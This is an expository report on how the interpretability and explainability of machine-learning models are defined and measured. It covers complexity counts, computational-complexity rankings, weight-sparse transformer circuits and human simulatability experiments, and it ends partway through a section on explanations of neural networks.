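# Measuring how interpretable a learned model is and how explainable its outputs are

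## What do interpretability and explainability mean?

A model learned from data is interpretable to the extent that a person can understand how it works inside, and explainable to the extent that a person can find out why it produced a particular output. Researchers have proposed many scores for both properties, but the terms have no settled meaning. The standards bodies ISO/IEC, in *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), acknowledge a "certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and use "explainability" as an umbrella term for the whole field.

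People need both interpretability and explainability for practical reasons. *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, notes that a lender in the United States who refuses credit must disclose the principal reasons. The applicant needs a reason for that one output and has little use for an account of the whole model. A hospital, however, may need to understand the whole model. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) retells the case of a model for predicting death from pneumonia that gave patients a lower risk if they also had asthma. Presumably those patients had done better because doctors treated them more aggressively, so a hospital that used the model for triage might have treated them less. The fault is a general rule about asthma, and someone who can read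 the model's rules has a fair chance of catching it before anyone relies on the outputs.

### Models, their parts, and explanations of them

In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) define a model as any fixed function $f_\theta$ that gives a prediction $f_\theta(x)$ for an input $x$. The parameters $\theta$ are numbers found by fitting the function to earlier data. Newton's law of gravity is a model in this sense, with a single parameter, the gravitational constant. A commercial neural network may have billions of parameters, but Gambhir and colleagues treat the two models as differing only in size.

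Three kinds of learned model come up repeatedly. A linear model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input, where each result determines the next test, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. A neural network passes the input through layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a non-linear function and passes the result on.

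An activation is a number that a network computes while it processes an input. Activations change from one input to the next, unlike parameters. "Feature" has several meanings. The March 2025 draft of the ISO/IEC specification uses it for a measurable property of an object or event. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, adds that a feature must be meaningful, so that a postal code counts and a pixel does not. For people who study the insides of networks, a feature is a pattern of activations that they take to represent one property of the input. From here on, this report uses the word only in this last sense and calls the quantities that go into a model its inputs. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that researchers believe carries out one task. Researchers may be wrong about what a pattern represents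 or what a subset does.

The ISO/IEC draft defines an explanation as a rationale or justification expressed in a form humans can understand. A rationale consists of causes that affected the model's decision, while a justification consists of grounds sufficient for that decision, whether or not they influenced it. Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant because of her postal code, but the bank cites her debts in its letter. The debts might well have been enough to justify a refusal, but the bank has still misreported why the model rejected her.

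Explanations also differ in how much they cover. In the same draft, a global explanation describes how a model's predictions come about in general, and a local one describes how a single prediction came about. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) makes the distinction relative: one explanation is local compared with another if it explains a subset of what the other explains. Its example is a network that has learned to output the absolute value of its input. The statement "the output is $|x|$" explains every output, while "the output is $x$" is simpler but explains only the outputs for positive inputs, so it is local relative to the first. Under this definition, an explanation of a single output is the extreme case, and many others fall between it and an account of the whole model.

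### How the definitions conflict

Lipton looked at papers that called their models interpretable and found that few defined the word. He sorted what they seemed to mean into two groups. One is transparency, which concerns how the model works and applies to the whole model, its parts and its training algorithm. A whole model is simulatable if a person can step through every calculation in reasonable time, given the input and parameters. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A training algorithm is transparent if one can prove things about it, such as that it will converge on a unique solution. Such a proof is possible for linear models but not in general for modern deep networks.

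Lipton's other group is post hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. Examples are a map of the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output, a verbal description from a second model, or a list of similar past cases. He points out that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency. They explain their decisions afterwards, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

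Broniatowski uses the two words almost the other way round. Drawing on experimental psychology, he says that interpreting an output means relating it to the system's purpose and the user's goals, while explaining it means describing the mechanism that led to it. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. A system could therefore be perfectly interpretable to a driver who knows nothing about engines. Broniatowski treats knowledge of the mechanism as part of explanation, whereas Lipton treats it as part of transparency.

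Erasmus and colleagues conclude that neural networks are already explainable. Their example is an 18-layer network that classifies mammograms by breast tissue density. One can deduce its classification of an image from all its weights and connections, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network assigns the most probable class. This satisfies a standard account of scientific explanation, due to the philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim, on which to explain something is to deduce it from laws and observed facts. A longer explanation is still an explanation, but it is harder to understand, and understanding depends on the person as well as on the explanation. Erasmus and colleagues use "interpretation" to mean turning an unmanageable explanation into a more understandable one.

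Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find this distinction "rather stipulative". Computer scientists work hard to make networks explainable, which would be odd if networks were already explainable. They also usually start with a model they don't understand, not with an explanation they want to interpret. Beisbart and Räz prefer to treat the two words as synonyms and define both through understanding. They seem right about usage, but Erasmus and colleagues point out that an explanation can be complete and correct and still be of no use to the radiologist who asked for it, and any score has to account for this.

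Gambhir and colleagues, who write for physicists, use "interpretability" to describe a model's structure. A model is interpretable if one can tell what its parts represent and roughly how its outputs depend on its inputs and parameters. Explainability concerns scientific content, and requires linking what one has learned about the model to existing knowledge of the subject. For example, cosmologists describe the density of dark matter halos with empirical formulas. They know how each parameter changes the curve but cannot say why the curve has that shape, so in this sense the model is interpretable but not fully explainable. Gambhir and colleagues hold that a model generally cannot be explainable without being interpretable, since one has to identify some component or behaviour of a model before relating it to anything.

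Gambhir and colleagues' claim that explaining a model's outputs requires interpreting the model is plausible. AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely difficult to interpret, yet biologists can partly explain its predictions by pointing out that parts of a protein that sit close together have correlated histories of mutation. Gambhir and colleagues reply that anyone able to discuss this mechanism must already have interpreted some of AlphaFold's structure. By that standard, every successful explanation involves some interpretation, which makes the claim hard to refute. The weaker reading, that giving a reason for an output requires at least partial access to how the model works, is more useful.

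From here on, interpretability means the degree to which a stated observer can understand a model's internal structure and how it computes. Explainability means the degree to which a stated observer can obtain correct and usable reasons for the model's individual outputs. The observer is a person or system with a stated background and a stated amount of time. This definition of interpretability is close to Gambhir and colleagues' and closer still to Leblanc's, which ties the degree of interpretability to a given person's capacity to understand the decision process from the model alone. The definition of explainability differs from both of theirs. Gambhir and colleagues require a link to domain knowledge, which a rejected borrower does not need. Leblanc uses "explainability" for the methods that produce explanations, which are not a property that a model can have to varying degrees.

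### Two models that separate the properties

A balanced decision tree of depth 12 has $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ leaves and 4,095 tests. Every input passes exactly 12 tests on its way to a leaf, and those tests and their answers give the reason for the output. If an observer needs five seconds per test, following one output takes a minute, while reading every test once takes more than five and a half hours. Even then, the observer probably could not describe what the tree does overall. The tree therefore has high explainability but low interpretability. Lipton notes the same gap between the size of a tree and the length of a path through it, and suggests that simulatability may therefore have two subtypes, one for the size of the model and one for the computation behind a single prediction.

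Now take a linear model with 10,000 inputs and a small coefficient on each. Its structure is plain. The score is

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{10{,}000}x_{10{,}000},$$

and anyone who knows this knows that each input acts independently of the others and that changing $x_i$ by one unit always changes the score by $w_i$. Reasons for single outputs are another matter. To make the case definite, let every coefficient be 0.01 or −0.01, let every input be 1 or −1, and let the model accept an applicant whose score is above zero. Suppose an applicant scores 1. Then 5,050 terms counted in her favour and 4,950 against. Naming ten of the favourable terms accounts for 0.1 of the score, and any other ten would have done as well. If a reason has to guarantee the result whatever the remaining inputs are, it must list 5,001 inputs, because with only 5,000 fixed the rest could cancel them.

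It is debatable whether this model is interpretable. Nobody could work through 10,000 multiplications by hand in reasonable time, and Lipton says that linear models with enough inputs lose simulatability and may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Individual coefficients can also mislead. In his example, the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. An observer who grasps the form of the linear model therefore understands how it computes, but that alone doesn't justify reading each coefficient as a fact about the world.

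In the tree, the 12 tests always suffice as a reason, but a shorter list might too, for example when both answers to the last test lead to the same output. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) compares how hard it is to compute the smallest set of input features that determines a model's output, either for one input (local) or for the model as a whole (global). The global version is harder for linear models, while the local version is harder for decision trees and neural networks. So a tree provides a reason for each output without extra computation, but finding the shortest reason may still take a lot. In the linear model above, the shortest reason is easy to find, since any 5,001 of the favourable terms will serve, but it is useless to a human reader.

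### What a graded claim must fix

A statement such as "this model is 80% interpretable" has no meaning on its own. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) expresses the goal of learning as finding the parameters that minimise prediction error, subject to the condition that the model $f$ is "interpretable" for some target entity $h$, but the formal conditions for meeting that requirement remain an open question. Lipton asks that any claim about interpretability specify a definition. A claim about how interpretable a model is needs to specify five things.

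How interpretable a model is depends first on the observer. Broniatowski thinks designers should ask "for whom?", and his review of the psychological literature indicates that people differ systematically in how well they can turn a detailed technical account into a meaning they can act on. What an engineer understands about the mammogram network may be opaque to the radiologist, and more so to the patient, so a score obtained with one group of observers does not carry over to another.

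Lipton's definition of simulatability also depends on what counts as "reasonable" time. He concedes that the word is subjective, though he thinks human limits keep the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. That still leaves a lot of room for disagreement. The whole tree has about 340 times as many tests as one path through it, so two people applying Lipton's definition in good faith could reach opposite verdicts on the tree by choosing different time limits. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose definition appears in the opacity literature that Beisbart and Räz review, uses the same vague term when he calls a computation opaque if it has too many relevant steps for a human to follow in reasonable time.

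A claim also has to specify what the observer should be able to predict or work out, such as the output for a given input, the effect of changing one input, or the smallest set of inputs that settles the result. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, rank classes of models by how much computation it takes to answer such questions about them. Under standard assumptions of complexity theory, they prove that linear models and trees are both more interpretable than neural networks. They find no clear order between linear models and trees, because the answer depends on the question. This is also true of the two examples above, where the effect of raising one input by a unit is much easier to work out from the linear model, but the reason an applicant was successful is easier to work out from the tree.

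A score can change with the input distribution, meaning which inputs it is computed over and how often each occurs, even when the model and the observer stay the same. For example, someone who believes that the absolute-value network copies its input will predict every output correctly if all the inputs are positive, 95% of them if 5% of the inputs are negative, and 50% if half are negative. All three figures are correct, but a reader who doesn't know the distribution can infer very little from them about what the person has understood.

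The last item is the amount of error tolerated. Erasmus and colleagues describe a common way of making a network $f$ understandable, by replacing it with a simpler function $g$ whose outputs stay close to those of $f$ on some measure, such as the squared difference summed over the inputs. Demanding a closer match usually makes $g$ more complicated. A decision tree can in principle approximate a network to any accuracy, but the trees that people extract from useful networks tend to be very large, and cutting them down reduces accuracy. Beisbart and Räz quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that an explanation that was always right would merely duplicate the original model. A score for a simplified account is therefore incomplete without the error that the simplification introduces.

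A claim that specifies all five can be checked. For the tree, the claim might be that a loan officer who knows what each input means, given the tree on paper and one minute per case, correctly predicts the model's decision for at least 99% of applications drawn at random from last year's. The claim leaves open whether success at that task amounts to understanding the tree, but experiments with people provide evidence on that question.

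People weigh the aspects of interpretability differently because they have different questions, but whether a model meets a particular requirement is a matter of fact. The loan officer, for example, either reaches 99% or falls short. This answer, from Beisbart and Räz, is better than the objection Leblanc would make, that interpretability remains an opinion because two judges can make sense of the same model in different ways and one cannot take over the other's view of it. Someone still has to decide whether a minute, a loan officer and last year's applications are the right choices, which depends on what the understanding is for.

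## Can interpretability be read off a model's size and structure?

Testing a claim about what a given person can understand requires an experiment with people, which is slow. Many researchers instead score the model alone by counting its coefficients, nodes or rules, and treat a lower count as a sign of a more interpretable model. These scores are quick to compute, and two people who apply the same one will get the same result, but it is less clear that the scores measure understanding.

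### Counting parts and operations

Researchers count different parts for different types of model. In a linear model they usually count the nonzero coefficients, since an input with a coefficient of zero has no effect. In a tree they count the nodes or leaves, and in a list of if-then rules they count the rules or the conditions in each one. A model with few such parts is sparse. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) lists ten technical challenges, the first of which is finding sparse decision trees and similar models.

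Other counts describe the function the model computes. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) counts the inputs a model uses, the interactions between them, and the inputs with a non-monotone effect, where increasing the input raises the output in some places and lowers it in others. If a model uses few inputs, with no interactions and only increasing effects, raising any of those inputs raises the output, whatever the values of the others. According to the paper, a model with low counts can still be complex.

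Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, count the operations needed to compute one output. Each test in a decision tree takes three operations: looking up the input, checking whether the path has reached a leaf, and choosing a branch. The leaf adds two more. In their example, an input that passes five tests takes 17 operations and one that passes ten takes 32. By the same rule, the tree of depth 12 from the previous section takes 38 operations for any input, because the 4,083 tests off the path add nothing. The linear model with 10,000 inputs takes about 20,000. An operation count therefore measures the work of following one output, which is closer to explainability than to interpretability.

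Slack and colleagues tested their count on people. They recruited 1,000 participants online and gave each a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model whose score is converted into a probability) and a neural network with one hidden layer of three units. The models were trained on artificial data with two to five inputs, so nobody could draw on knowledge of the subject. Participants first worked out a model's yes-or-no output for one input, then said what the output would be if one of the input's values changed. Guessing would be right half the time on either task. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried.

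On the first task, 77% of participants were right about the tree, 64% about the logistic regression and 60% about the network. After the change to the input, 77% were right about the tree and 62% about the logistic regression, but only 54% about the network, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Participants got both answers right 64% of the time for the tree, 46% for the logistic regression and 36% for the network.

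People took longer as the operation count rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a network. Accuracy on the trees fell as the count rose, but Slack and colleagues found no clear trend within the other two types, whose counts covered a narrower range. They suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations. However, only the networks were that large, so the study can't separate the effect of a high count from that of being a network. The worksheets also led participants through each multiplication in order, so a correct first answer may show little more than careful arithmetic.

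### Description length

Another approach is to measure how many bits it takes to write the model down. Gambhir and colleagues regard interpretability as analogous to this description length, and specifically to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Unlike a count of parts, description length reflects regularities in the model. If every coefficient in the 10,000-input linear model were 0.01, the model would reduce to "accept if more inputs are 1 than −1", even though it would still have 10,000 non-zero coefficients.

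No algorithm can find the shortest program in every case, so in practice the description length depends on how someone chooses to encode the model. The original linear model takes about 10,000 bits, one per coefficient, because each coefficient is either 0.01 or −0.01. If each test in the tree examines one of 64 yes-or-no inputs, naming that input takes 6 bits. Each leaf takes one bit for its output, so the tree's 4,095 tests and 4,096 leaves take 4,095 × 6 + 4,096 = 28,666 bits.

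Programmers also use a count called cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a program, which Slack and colleagues mention as a possible score for a whole model. The tree has one path per leaf. The linear model, written as a long sum followed by one comparison, has two. The four scores disagree about which model is simpler:

| Score | Tree of depth 12 | Linear model with 10,000 inputs |
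|---|---|---|
| Parts | 4,095 tests | 10,000 coefficients |
| Operations for one output | 38 | about 20,000 |
| Independent paths | 4,096 | 2 |
| Description length | about 28,700 bits | about 10,000 bits |

The tree does better on the first two scores and the linear model on the last two. This is roughly as expected, because the operation count concerns a single output, while the last two scores concern the whole model. If only one of these scores is reported as "the complexity" of a model, the choice of score determines which model ranks better.

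Gambhir and colleagues would probably not want their analogy taken this literally. They hold that interpretability depends mainly on a model's form, so that Newton's law is equally interpretable whether the gravitational constant is $6.67 \times 10^{-11}$ or 1. A bit count charges for the extra digits. They do allow that special values, such as zero, can make a model more transparent. (Surprise accounting, a later use of bits, scores an explanation together with whatever it leaves unexplained.)

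### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

Barceló and colleagues also rank model classes without an observer. They compare how fast the worst-case computation needed to answer a given question about an output grows with the size of the model. They consider one class of models more interpretable than another, with respect to that question, if answering it for the first belongs to an easier complexity class.

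Barceló and colleagues compare three classes, all with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. The first is free binary decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches may merge again, and no path tests the same input twice. The others are linear models with a threshold and multilayer neural networks. The questions are:

- What is the smallest number of inputs one must change to flip the output?
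- What is the smallest set of inputs that settles the output, whatever the others are?
- Does a given set of inputs settle the output?
- If some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to acceptance?

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest settling set | NP-complete | polynomial | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
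| Check a settling set | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Count acceptances | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows a polynomial method for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. They also believe that $\Sigma_2^p$-complete problems are harder than these, and that #P-complete counting problems are even harder.

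The first row shows why the models differ. In a linear model, each input contributes separately, so one can rank the inputs by how much they support the current output and flip them in that order. The applicant from the previous section had a score of 1. Flipping a favourable input lowers her score by 0.02, so 50 flips bring it to zero and she is rejected. In a decision diagram, one can work up from the leaves, recording at each node the fewest changes that would lead to the other output. Neither method works for multilayer networks in general, because the effect of one input may depend on all the others.

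Networks are the hardest class on every question except exact counting, which is just as hard for linear models. Barceló and colleagues also compared shallow and deep networks. The standard complexity classes show no difference between them, since the questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. A finer analysis, which treats the number of permitted changes as a small quantity separate from the network's size, does show one. Under an unproven but standard kind of assumption, and with limits on the precision of the weights, networks with 6 layers are more interpretable than networks with 36 with respect to the smallest change. The theorem does not establish whether the same holds for 6 layers compared with 12.

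A particular model can also be easier to analyze than a worst-case result suggests. A network with five yes-or-no inputs has only 32 possible input combinations, so a person could answer all four questions by listing them. Counting the inputs a model accepts is intractable for linear models in general, but it is easy for the 10,000-input model because its coefficients all have the same size, so a standard formula gives the answer. Barceló and colleagues prove more generally that counting is feasible for linear models whose coefficients are whole numbers of moderate size, and that good approximations are feasible for all linear models.

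Conversely, a polynomial-time method may not help a person. A computer can instantly find the smallest change for the depth-12 tree, but a reader with the tree on paper may have to consider all 4,096 leaves. Barceló and colleagues describe their work as a study of how a formal notion of interpretability relates to folk wisdom about a subjective one, and they do not claim to have found the right definition. All their questions concern single outputs, so the ranking bears more directly on how much computation it takes to find reasons for the outputs of a class of models than on whether anyone can grasp the models' structure.

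### Networks with few connections

An ordinary language model has too many non-zero weights (the parameters that connect its units) for counting them to be useful. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a study from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models to have few non-zero weights. Their models are transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and learn to predict the next token (a word or fragment of text) in Python code. After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduce the number of non-zero weights allowed during the first half of training, and in the sparsest models about one weight in 1,000 stays non-zero. Each unit then has few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many units.

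Gao and colleagues score a model by the size of the circuits that perform particular tasks. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they look for the smallest set of nodes that can still perform it. A node is a neuron or one of the channels through which layers exchange information. They ablate the other nodes by freezing each at its average activation over the training text. An optimisation procedure learns which nodes to keep by jointly minimising the task error and the number of nodes. A final search then adjusts that number until the loss reaches a target, usually 0.15. Assuming natural logarithms, this corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token. The score is the geometric mean, over the tasks, of the number of edges in each circuit, where an edge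 is a non-zero weight between remaining nodes.

The score is based on the idea that if a network is easy to untangle, a small self-contained part of it should be enough for each simple behaviour. Circuits must be compared at the same target loss, because a circuit can always be made smaller if it does the task less well. Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense model (one in which nearly all weights are non-zero) that predicted code about equally well. At any given loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

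Some of these circuits are small enough to describe in full. The one for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. In another circuit, the model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause errors. The full model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This result is better evidence that the circuit is understood than its small size is.

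Sparsity reduces capability, which Gao and colleagues measure by how well the model predicts text from its training distribution. With the total number of weights held constant, allowing fewer non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant makes the circuits smaller and improves the predictions. The wider model would nonetheless score worse on description length, because specifying which weights are non-zero takes more bits when there are more possible positions. Training on more text improved prediction but generally made the circuits larger. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to scale them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable. They do not expect this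 kind of model ever to match the capability of frontier models.

They also call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Circuit size also depends on the choice of unit. A note by a member of the team, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, points out that sparse weights guarantee sparse circuits only if one treats the model's neurons and channels as its features. Researchers who study dense models often count the features found by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in a dense model's feed-forward layers are as sparse a basis as these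 features, although these researchers had expected neurons to be a poor unit. Comparing two circuit sizes therefore means little unless both use the same unit and the same method of finding the circuit.

A more serious doubt is whether the small circuits show how the model works. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the model's true computations. This could happen because the pruning method looks for any set of nodes that can do the task once the others are frozen, and such a set might do it in a way the intact network does not. Gao and colleagues also rescale the pruned model's outputs to improve its calibration, and say it is unclear whether this is principled. They accept that their ablation test is an imperfect check of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches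 the computation that produced the output. If Drori is right, the 16-fold difference partly measures how easy it is to find a small substitute for the model's own method.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, test individual weights without choosing tasks. They remove one non-zero weight, find the places in ordinary text where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovers no more than 25%. The rule must also apply to no more than half of all positions, which excludes rules so broad that they would pass trivially. The strictest version of the test requires the rule to pass reliably on ten fresh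 samples of text.

On that version, 15% of the sampled weights passed in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in a sparse model that Drori trained on simple stories, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model. The models ranked in the same order whichever of four language models wrote the rules, although pass rates on a looser version of the test varied by up to about 30 percentage points. So sparsity seems to make individual weights easier to describe, and this evidence doesn't depend on pruning. But about 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model had no reliable short description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their rates as a lower bound, because the rules are short Python tests on nearby tokens and cannot easily express meaning or longer context. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight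 matters, not what it does.

### Whether simple models are easier to understand

All of these scores assume that a simpler model is easier to understand. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) lists this among the assumptions that researchers tend to treat as true by definition, and warns that complexity can be a misleading proxy for interpretability. One of its examples is that linear regression is a very simple one-layer neural network, so the name of a model's class doesn't show how interpretable the model is.

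The philosopher Tim Räz, in *ML Interpretability: Simple Isn't Easy* (2022), examined models usually considered simple and found that they are interpretable for different reasons. A reader can see what each input contributes in a linear model and can follow a path through a tree. If there are several ways to understand models, no single measure of simplicity is likely to track all of them. The earlier table of four scores illustrates the problem, as does a model whose 10,000 coefficients come from a random number generator with a known starting value. That model can be described very briefly by giving the generator and starting value, which reproduce every coefficient, but a reader couldn't learn from this description which inputs matter.

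Experiments on rule-based models also give the assumption only partial support. Slack and colleagues summarise six studies by Isaac Lage and others, with 900 participants, on decision sets (collections of if-then rules). People took longer to use more complex sets, but the studies found no significant effect on accuracy. At least for the sizes studied, length may therefore be a fair guide to how much effort a model takes to use, but not to whether people get the answer right.

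Comparing different types of model is harder still. In *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim ask how to compare a model that is sparse in features, meaning here that it uses few inputs, with one that is sparse in prototypes, meaning that it classifies a case by its resemblance to a few stored examples. Five inputs and five prototypes can't be compared by number alone, because a prototype might be a whole patient record that a doctor takes in at a glance, or an image with thousands of pixels.

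One reasonable approach is to compare counts only within one family of models. If two trees use the same inputs and predict equally well, but one has 15 leaves and the other has 4,096, few people would need an experiment to decide which is more interpretable. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which compares 16 methods on 216 datasets. They use sparsity as a proxy for interpretability in linear models and size as a proxy in trees, but they don't rank different types of model by interpretability because they see no consistent and objective way to do so. They also found that methods that explicitly optimise for sparse structure take significantly longer to train.

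The reply holds for large differences but is weaker for small ones. Slack and colleagues describe another study by Lage's group, which included people in the process of choosing a decision tree. The process ended up optimising different measures for different datasets, such as the number of nodes or the average path length. Even for trees, then, someone has to decide what to count, and a count can rank two trees without showing whether a particular loan officer could use either.

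## Does predicting a model's outputs show that a person understands it?

One way to test whether a loan officer can use a particular decision tree is to give her the tree and ask what it will output for some new applications. Researchers call her accuracy at this task simulatability. Lipton's definition is narrower and requires the person to step through every calculation, whereas other researchers apply the term even to people who see only explanations of a model. Simulatability is a more direct measure than counting a model's parts because it involves a real person, but it relies on the assumption that people who can predict a model's outputs understand the model.

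### Teaching people what a program has learned

In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning, which *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) summarises. A weak learner predicts better as it receives more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who has studied only the data. Muggleton and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to test a system against the ultra-strong criterion, and they attribute this to the lack of a working definition of comprehension.

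Their own definition is modelled on the reading tests that schools give to children. The comprehensibility of a program $P$ for a population $S$ is the average accuracy with which people from $S$ can use $P$ to classify new cases, after studying it briefly and without seeing it again. In symbols,

$$C(S,P) = \Pr\left[h_s(x) = P(x)\right],$$

where $s$ is a person drawn at random from $S$, $x$ is a new case drawn at random from the program's domain, and $h_s(x)$ is that person's answer. A second quantity, the inspection time $T(S,P)$, is how long people study the program on average before they apply it. Now let $E$ be a set of training examples and $M(E)$ the program that a learning algorithm produces from them. The algorithm is ultra-strong if people who study $M(E)$ classify new cases more accurately than people who study only $E$.

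Muggleton and colleagues tested Metagol, a system that learns if-then rules about relations between objects, with 43 cognitive science students who knew the programming language Prolog. The students worked on an invented chemistry problem whose hidden rule had the same structure as "grandparent of". One group of 22 first tried to work out the rule from examples. Thirteen wrote down an answer and one got it right. Excluding that student, the group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new questions before seeing Metagol's rules and 5.24 afterwards. The second group, of 21 students, saw the rules straight away and averaged 4.33, which is not significantly different from 5.24.

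This is a large improvement, but the starting score is oddly low. Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing on those alone would give 2.5 on average. Presumably many students left questions blank or answered "don't know", in which case part of the gain may reflect a greater willingness to answer. Metagol's rules were also correct, so a student who applied them correctly was both predicting the program's output and solving the chemistry problem. The experiment therefore can't separate knowledge of the model from knowledge of the subject.

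*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) accepts the result as the first demonstration of ultra-strong learning and argues that systems built to do science should aim for it. But *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) reports that, in a later test than the first demonstration, explanations written by language models were not yet enough to teach people a strategy for active learning, in which the learner chooses what to examine next.

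### Models with visible coefficients

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, varied how much of a model people could see. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood, most with the help of a linear model. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight inputs. Only some participants saw the coefficients, but everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction, so any difference in behaviour on those apartments came from how the model was presented.

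The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 of whom had no model. The others practised on ten apartments, seeing the model's predictions and the actual prices. For each of 12 new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. On ordinary apartments, their guesses about the model were most accurate when they could see the coefficients of the two-input version. The reported test statistic implies an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations over the other groups. The eight-input version with visible coefficients was harder to predict than any other, including the versions with hidden coefficients. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same pattern.

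One of the unusual apartments at the end of the test had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and because the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, its prediction was far too high. People who could see that coefficient corrected the model less than people who could not, even though seeing it might be expected to help them spot the problem. The difference was small in the first experiment, at about 0.2 standard deviations, and about 0.3 in the second. For a less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, seeing the coefficients did not significantly change how far people departed from the model's prediction.

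In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they learned about the model, and the disadvantage disappeared. When the researchers dropped that step in the fourth experiment, it returned, at between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. They also warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and visible coefficients had no significant effect on this group. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the coefficients drew people's attention away from the apartment. In the first two experiments, people who could simulate the model well may also have anchored on its inflated price. Those who saw no coefficients apparently assumed, wrongly, that the model's price would reflect the odd layout, but their own estimates were better.

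So people who can predict a model's outputs may still fail to notice its mistakes. Showing people the coefficients and using fewer inputs also didn't make them follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where on average they would have done better to accept its predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues regard interpretability as a hidden property that affects several kinds of behaviour, each of which has to be measured separately. Their evidence comes from lay people using one simple model of house prices, and an experienced valuer might well have noticed the extra bathrooms.

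### Explanations of neural networks

Nobody can usefully read all the parameters of a large network, so most studies of networks give people explanations instead. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked 32 undergraduates to predict the outputs of two networks and collected 2,166 predictions. The students had all taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One network judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, and the other judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

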